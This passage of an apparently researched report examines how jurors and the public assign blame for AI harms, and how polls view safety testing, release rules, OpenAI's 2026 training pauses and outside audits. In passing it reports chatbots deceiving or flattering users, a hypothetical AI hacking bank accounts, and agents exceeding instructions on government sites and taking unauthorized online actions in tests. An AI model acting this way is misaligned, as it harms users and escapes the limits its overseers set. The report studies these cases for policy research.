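Before dividing the fault, jurors judged whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues used these answers to test the Path Model on unintended harm. When one party met more of the conditions than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% by chance.

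The model therefore predicts fairly well who receives more blame, but not how much. This agrees better with Malle and colleagues than with Mandel, because the ranking of parties that had all helped cause the harm depended partly on their duty and ability. A juror who learns that a developer skipped a test will probably blame the developer more than a party that had no duty to test, but the model can't predict how many percentage points of blame the skipped test will add.

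In the last round, some jurors learned about rules under which a small change in assigned fault can greatly change the amount owed. One such rule can make a deployer pay the user's share too if the deployer's own fault reaches 51%. After hearing about rules like this, few jurors moved their verdicts across a threshold (10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who heard only about rules without thresholds).

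One juror raised the deployer's share in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the data would be safe. The case description didn't mention any such assurance. The juror may have wanted the victim to be paid and looked for a reason, but when a company has publicly promised safety, jurors can make the same argument without inventing the assurance.

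### Blame for manipulation, and what disclaimers do

Harm from a chatbot can be less obvious than a theft or a lost file. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 interviewees, most of them young, who was responsible for each of 11 examples of manipulative or deceptive chatbot answers.

When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counselor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 blamed the model, 2 blamed the user, and 2 blamed nobody. When a chatbot gave academic references that appeared to be made up, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. When a chatbot flattered a user about his intelligence, 6 people blamed the user, and one explained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

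The Path Model offers a plausible explanation for the difference. Whether people connect a bad answer with the company's work may depend on how deliberate the answer looks. People who thought the company had designed the behavior were judging what they saw as an intentional act, and several suspected that the company profited from it. Invented references look more like a malfunction. But a model can produce a false license or a false reference without anyone having planned it, and a developer can test for both before release.

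Shi and colleagues also found that disclaimers made responsibility harder to assign. One participant held the model and the company responsible but thought the disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". The researchers conclude that some people saw disclaimers as an attempt to deflect blame. That comment expresses uncertainty more than accusation, and the paper does not report how many participants held either view.

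A disclaimer could easily lead some people to blame the user more and others to blame the company more. Under the Path Model, a user who has read that a chatbot makes mistakes is more blameworthy because she was better able to prevent the harm by checking its answer. But the disclaimer is also evidence that the company knew about the mistakes. Participants will find it evasive if they focus on what the company knew, and fair if they focus on the user's chance to check.

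### Does testing protect a company or expose it?

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied how jurors treat a company that had examined a danger in advance. He asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider car accidents. The cases differed in whether and how the manufacturer had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the risk. In each case with an analysis, the company had decided that the improvement wasn't worth the cost.

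Jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, when the company had done such an analysis. If the company had placed a higher value on safety, jurors used that figure as a starting point and awarded more.

Viscusi saw the same reaction in real trials. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. Another jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million over the death of a six-year-old boy who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. A new latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with one child's death, instead of comparing the total cost with the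 number of deaths the change would prevent. (A jury's award isn't always what a company pays, because judges can reduce or overturn it.)

Viscusi considers this reaction a mistake. No law punishes a company for studying a risk, and everyone is safer when companies do. On this view, a jury should judge only whether the company struck a reasonable balance between risk and cost. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer at a cost of $11 per car.

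The Path Model also supports a defense of the jurors. A company that calculated the danger of a latch and sold the car anyway made a choice, so people will examine its reasons. If they think saving money is a bad reason for accepting a death, they will blame that company more than one that carelessly never thought about the latch. Viscusi would answer that every carmaker accepts some deaths to keep cars affordable, whether or not it writes the calculation down.

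In later experiments, described in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that awards also varied with how the company's analysis was explained at trial. Mock jurors didn't follow instructions meant to bring their awards into line with economic principles. Judges may react differently. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did.

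#### What this means for an AI developer

Nobody appears to have repeated Viscusi's experiment with an AI company. His car companies are more like the developer that found its AI could help attack banks and released it to beat its rivals than like one that repairs a fault it finds, or one that tests carefully and finds nothing. So his results are evidence that people punish companies for knowingly leaving a danger in place, but not that people punish testing itself.

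A calculation with invented figures shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster for which a jury would award $100 million, or $200 million if the company had known about the danger.

| What the company does | Chance of a disaster | Award if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Tests, and repairs most of what it finds | 2% | $200 million | $4 million |
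| Tests, and releases the model unrepaired | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |

Testing saves a company money here as long as the repairs reduce the risk by more than the company's knowledge increases the award. A company that intends to fix the problems it finds has good reason to test, even if jurors are as harsh as the ones Viscusi describes. But if it expects to release the model whatever the tests show, it would save money by not testing, which is the incentive that worries Viscusi.

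AI developers' own safety rules can lead them to write the kind of document for which Viscusi's jurors punished companies. OpenAI, for example, has committed to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. After an accident, a lawyer could present that record as proof either that the company had thought carefully or that it had knowingly risked other people's safety. A lawyer could do the same with a system card in which a developer admits a weakness.

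The law can also make careful testing less of a defense. According to Nguyen and colleagues, European Union rules apply strict liability to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was negligent. The public may still ask whether the company tested well, even when a court doesn't have to.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the bank story in which the AI chose to hack the accounts and changing only one sentence about the developer. Depending on the group, that sentence would say that the developer tested the AI well and found nothing, found the danger and tried to fix it but failed, found the danger and released the AI anyway, or tested too little. A fifth group would read nothing about testing. If people blamed the careful developer less than the one whose testing went unmentioned, testing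 would protect a company's reputation. If they blamed both equally, they would probably be judging the developer by the outcome or assuming that a good test would have found the fault.

#### Allegations and findings

Participants in the bank studies read that an investigation had "revealed" what the developer did. But after a real incident, the public usually hears one side's claims long before any court decides whether they are true.

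Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots and have sued the companies behind them. One of the teenagers, Adam Raine, had used ChatGPT. Carro and Lagnado cite an August 2025 Guardian article whose headline reports the family's lawyer's claim that OpenAI "knew it was broken", which is an allegation and not a court's finding.

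If a court found the allegation true, OpenAI would be in the position of the developer that ignored a warning. An allegation that a company rushed its safety tests is different because it concerns what the company should have found out. Besides showing that the testing period was short, a plaintiff would need evidence that longer testing would probably have revealed the danger and that the company could then have prevented the harm.

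Newspaper readers may not distinguish a lawyer's accusation from a court's finding. Someone who already believes that AI companies rush their products to market may read a lawyer's claim that a company knew about a defect and remember it as fact. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a court found the developer knew about the defect, and telling others that a lawyer claims this and the company denies it. If both groups blamed the developer equally, an accusation alone would damage a company's reputation as much as a court's finding.

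## How people respond to safety frameworks, release rules and pauses

People who would blame a company for skipping a safety test will probably also want a law that requires one. Large majorities in the US and the UK want such laws, but pollsters have asked about several rules, and some of the support is weaker than it appears.

*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) has the highest figures for the US. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored the survey itself and questioned 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is a national US poll published on September 30. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports how 2,000 adults answered questions from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll of registered voters. For the UK, Parker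 gives further results from the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 1,928 adults.

| Poll | What people supported | Cost named in the question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2026 | Companies must publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | None | 89% |
| US, June 2026 | The most powerful systems need an independent review before deployment | None | 89% |
| US, June 2026 | The federal government may block the release of a system found to pose a risk | None | 80% |
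| US, October 2025 | Companies must prove their systems are safe before releasing them | None | 76% |
| UK, late 2025 | Safety testing is mandatory | None | 82% |
| UK, late 2025 | No AI product goes on offer until it is "proved to be safe" | Things slow down | 89% |
| US, September 2026 | Companies must meet independent safety standards | AI development slows down | 86% |
| US, December 2025 | A careful approach, instead of rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Slower progress in a race with China | About 80% |

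Some of the differences come from the answer options. Verasight's figures for and against publishing test results add up to 100%, so everyone counted took a side. Demand Progress let people say they were unsure, and 12% did. Excluding unsure respondents raises Demand Progress's figure from 76% to 86% (76 out of 88) and Quinnipiac's from 86% to 91%.

Demand Progress wants stricter rules, yet its figure is the lowest in the table, so its sponsorship doesn't seem to have inflated the result much. The order of the questions may have made people slightly more likely to demand proof of safety, because in the published results that question comes right after one about whether AI could soon be dangerous, for instance by developing biological weapons or blackmailing users.

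### What agreement leaves open

People can support a safety rule in a survey without giving anything up, and many have never thought about the subject. Verasight's other questions did let people say they didn't know, and the answers give an idea of how many. Asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 35% weren't sure. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe, probably referring to Claude Fable 5, which the government had restricted days earlier. Fifty-six percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

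The 89% who want companies to publish test results could include this many people with no real opinion. Suppose 35% of the sample had no real opinion about publication and all of them chose "support" anyway. The other supporters would make up 54% of the sample, or 83% of the people who did have an opinion. If 56% had no real opinion, the other supporters would make up 75% of the people who did. Supporters would still easily outnumber opponents in that case, but only a third of all adults would have a settled view in favor.

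People may also mean different things by proof. Taken literally, the British statement and the Demand Progress question set a standard that no developer could meet, because even a perfect test record can't rule out rare failures. Some respondents may have wanted AI companies to test as carefully as carmakers do. Others may think that a test can prove a chatbot safe, and any workable law from Congress would disappoint them.

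Support for a rule doesn't show whether someone thinks it already exists. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher frustrated by President Trump's opposition to AI regulation, as saying "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Another person could support mandatory tests just as firmly because she assumes the law already requires them and wants to keep it that way.

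Some pollsters brief people on an issue before asking their opinion, to avoid uninformed answers. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) presents AI's benefits and then the concerns about it, including that criminals could use AI to take down energy grids. This method can show what people would think after hearing both sides. It is less useful for predicting how they will react to a news story, since most readers get no such briefing.

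Polls are also hard to compare because their wording differs. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed survey data from around the world and warned that simple differences in terminology can produce very different answers. They knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI that repeats the same questions.

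### Questions that name a cost

In the British survey, 89% of people wanted to hold products back until companies had proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Fewer (82%) wanted mandatory safety testing, though that statement mentioned no drawback. The two statements differ in other ways, but mentioning a delay didn't put most people off.

Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast won't mind a delay much. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, which makes this one of the better polls on the subject. However, people can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to testing. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main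 worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and testing the trucks thoroughly would not ease that worry.

Falling behind other countries may be a more serious drawback. In the British survey, 38% agreed that it is important to keep up on AI "even if this means lighter rules". Since 89% wanted proof of safety before a product was made available, at least 27% (89 + 38 − 100) must have agreed with both statements. These people might want strict rules on safety and light rules on everything else. Some may have agreed with whatever they read.

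A forced choice avoids that problem, because nobody can agree with both sides. In the Fox News poll, respondents chose caution over speed by about four to one. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, had likely voters choose between policies in June 2026, and mandatory safety and security standards won every comparison that included them. But a pollster can make one option sound better than the other. Fox News linked caution with managing risks to the US in its question, but didn't ask people to assume that caution would let China take the lead.

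Offering more choices can also show how far people want to go. When Quinnipiac offered four opinions about what US companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. Events during that year could explain some of the gap, but someone who would prefer a slowdown may well say yes to a pause if the pollster doesn't mention slowing down.

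*Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey in which Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, asked 1,000 US adults directly about the consequences. Just Capital ran the survey on August 18, 2026. It didn't choose the respondents at random, so the results have no reliable margin of error.

| | All adults | People who use AI daily |
|---|---|---|
| Support slowing or pausing AI so that each release gets a more careful evaluation | 72% | 78% |
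| Would trust AI models more after a slowdown | 55% | 72% |
| See more competition from Chinese models as a major problem if development paused | 33% | 46% |
| See the loss of US technological or military dominance as a major problem if development paused | 40% | 45% |

Daily users were more worried about the downsides of a slowdown but also more likely to support one. They may have the most to gain from reliable models, and a bad release would affect them first. But respondents could also consider a downside a major problem and still accept it. Among those who supported a pause, 23% named no specific concern for companies to address during it. Data privacy and security (21%) came up about as often as safety and loss of control (20%).

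None of these questions require respondents to weigh safety against a downside for themselves. A harder question would be whether an outside review is worth it if it delays each new model by six months and adds $5 a month to a subscription.

### Who should do the checking

People who support independent review also disagree about who should be in charge. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 Americans in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organization RAND, and weighted the answers to match the population. They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10.

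They then asked about these systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, which fits the uncertainty in Verasight's survey, but someone who distrusts every institution on the list would give the same answer. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

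These choices are hard to interpret because the question didn't separate operating an AI system from overseeing it. Someone could want OpenAI to run its own models and a government agency to inspect them, but respondents had no way to say so.

Sargent and colleagues also looked at how the importance people placed on monitoring related to whom they trusted, after accounting for age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. In their model, the odds of choosing an arrangement are the chance that someone picks it divided by the chance that she picks "none of the above". Each extra point of importance multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by 1.23 (*e* to the power of 0.208), so a person who rated monitoring at 10 had about 2.3 times the odds of a similar person who rated it at 6. The odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9% per point.

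Just Capital's respondents were divided too. 23% chose a federal agency like the FDA, 18% a coalition of AI industry leaders and 13% an international board of industry experts, while 20% weren't sure. (Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily users, but it also reports that 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, so the 23% probably describes all adults.) When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should decide on the development of advanced AI, AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

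People don't have much confidence in governments either. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Although 80% of Verasight's respondents would let the US government block a risky release, only 49% would generally give it the final say in a dispute with AI companies, and 16% would give the companies the final say. Most of the drop from 80% to 49% could be due to respondents choosing "not sure", because 75% of those who took a side chose the government.

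### Voluntary promises and the demand for laws

The polls above cover laws and general attitudes, not companies' own safety frameworks. Verasight came closest by asking about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their industry. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were meant mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, 15% saw equal parts public interest and self-interest, and 33% couldn't say. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

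People with so little trust might see a published framework as another self-serving act. But a company's promise can also make a law seem less urgent, even to people who don't much admire the company. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this on environmental policy, in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted modest voluntary programs, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

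Companies might therefore be able to prevent strict laws by making mild promises. AI may not follow the same pattern, since people have long experience of pollution and very little of advanced AI. If AI does follow it, joint promises by all the big developers should reduce the demand for regulation more than one company's framework does. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every frontier AI company had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter by August 2026. Public demand for rules was still very high that September, but nobody knows how high it would have been without the letter.

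If legislators drop a law because a company made a promise, the law doesn't come back if the company later changes its mind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Companies that only use AI have often promised nothing. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies and found that 10% disclosed a policy or principles on preventing harm, deception or manipulation by AI, and that nearly half disclosed nothing on any of nine AI issues.

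### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026, the public could see OpenAI apply its safety framework. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave two reasons for new precautions, the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had stopped some training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, while smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued.

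OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after announcing a pause in training. This didn't break a promise, because chief executive Sam Altman had said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But it might have looked like a broken promise, since "OpenAI pauses training" could easily suggest that the whole company had stopped.

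Axios reports that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. People could conclude that OpenAI was being more careful than Anthropic, or that OpenAI's models were more dangerous. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought the effort was legitimate, but said its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure.

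A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that on Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours later, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models, would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, so it apparently began before the public heard of it.

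That same month, OpenAI also held back a new model that had fallen short in safety tests. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would want a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. OpenAI's decision shows that a company's own tests can delay a release, although none of the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had stopped one.

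#### Polls before and after the pauses

Several polls from 2026 could lead readers to look for an effect on public opinion. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an Ipsos survey from March. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers an earlier Quinnipiac poll from the same month, and Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026) covers a YouGov poll for The Economist. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a poll published between OpenAI's two announcements.

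| Date in 2026 | Announcement by OpenAI | Poll result |
|---|---|---|
| March | None | 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down (Ipsos) |
| March | None | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) |
| May | None | 71% thought AI was progressing too quickly (YouGov) |
| August 18 | First pause | 72% supported slowing or pausing (Just Capital) |
| September 18 | None | Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News) |
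| September 24–28 | Second pause | 64% thought AI was developing too fast (AP-NORC) |
| September 30 | None | 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and 53% expected more harm than good (Quinnipiac) |

Comparing these polls can't show whether the pauses reassured or alarmed people, because the pollsters used different questions and samples. Comparing YouGov's 71% with AP-NORC's 64% would suggest that the pauses reassured people, while comparing Ipsos's 66% with Quinnipiac's 77% would suggest that they alarmed them. Support for a slowdown also long predates the pauses. The Public Citizen memo cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow the development of AI.

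Quinnipiac's question about harm is the only one in the table with results from both before and after the first pause. After rising by 11 points in the year before March, the share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The pauses therefore coincided with no clear change in the answers. But the question is about people's daily lives, and someone could come to trust OpenAI's safety work more and still expect AI to take her job.

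AP-NORC's data might allow a better comparison. OpenAI announced its second pause while the interviews were under way, so researchers could compare people who answered before the announcement with those who answered after it. If each group contained half the sample, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.8 points, twice the margin for the whole poll, so only a fairly large shift would be detectable. The cause of even a large shift would be uncertain, because news of the incidents on government websites came out on the same day as the pause, and early respondents may differ from late ones.

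### The charge of safety-washing

Some people thought the August pause was mostly safety-washing, which means presenting safety work so that a company looks safer than the work warrants. Online commenters quoted by 刘 asked what evidence would let outsiders check that OpenAI had strengthened its security and red-teamed its models, as it said it had. Some called the pause marketing. Others wondered whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

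In September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed to OpenAI's shortage of computing power as another possible motive for Altman's talk of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that needs its computers for paying customers gives up less by pausing its training.

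A company can profit from a pause and still have a good reason for it, so motive alone doesn't prove safety-washing. The danger was real. Hugging Face was an outside victim, and in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test. OpenAI also bore some costs. Forlini reports that OpenAI estimated the new monitoring would increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most about 0.2% of the $6.7 billion in quarterly revenue that 刘 cites. The delay to OpenAI's largest training runs may have cost far more, but outsiders can't estimate the amount.

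The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it was responding to a real problem, but it doesn't show that the response was good enough. OpenAI hadn't published a full technical account of the break-in when it announced its new safeguards, and Forlini concluded that without one it was difficult to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Safety-washing is a gap between what a company claims and what it has done, and outsiders could see only what OpenAI claimed.

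### Outside audits as an answer

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", and that publishing more can't solve the problem alone, because some details have to stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts.

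Their proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and look at risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so no audit today could fully satisfy someone who suspects OpenAI of disguising a failed training run as a pause. But auditors would have access to records of how a company divides its computing power and could interview its staff, which would do much to establish whether the largest runs had stopped.

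Auditors can also have conflicts of interest. A company that pays for its own audit may look for a lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Some of the paper's authors work for Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four organizations that OpenAI chose for its pilot of on-site assessments. These authors may gain if audits become common, though they also know better than most people what a company can hide from an on-site assessor.

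The public supports outside review of AI, but perhaps doesn't see it as a reason to trust AI. In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents wanted the law to require outside review, but in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues it ranked last among eight ways to increase trust in AI.

Some experts think voluntary steps distract from the laws people want. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and called for enforceable rules led by governments. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold back its model, but didn't want such decisions to depend on a company's voluntary process.

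In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported requiring a review shortly before release, but such a review could come too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover a company's internal use of its models too. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Most of the poll questions cover only release. Quinnipiac's question about standards for companies that are "developing" AI comes closer to covering training, and 86% said yes.
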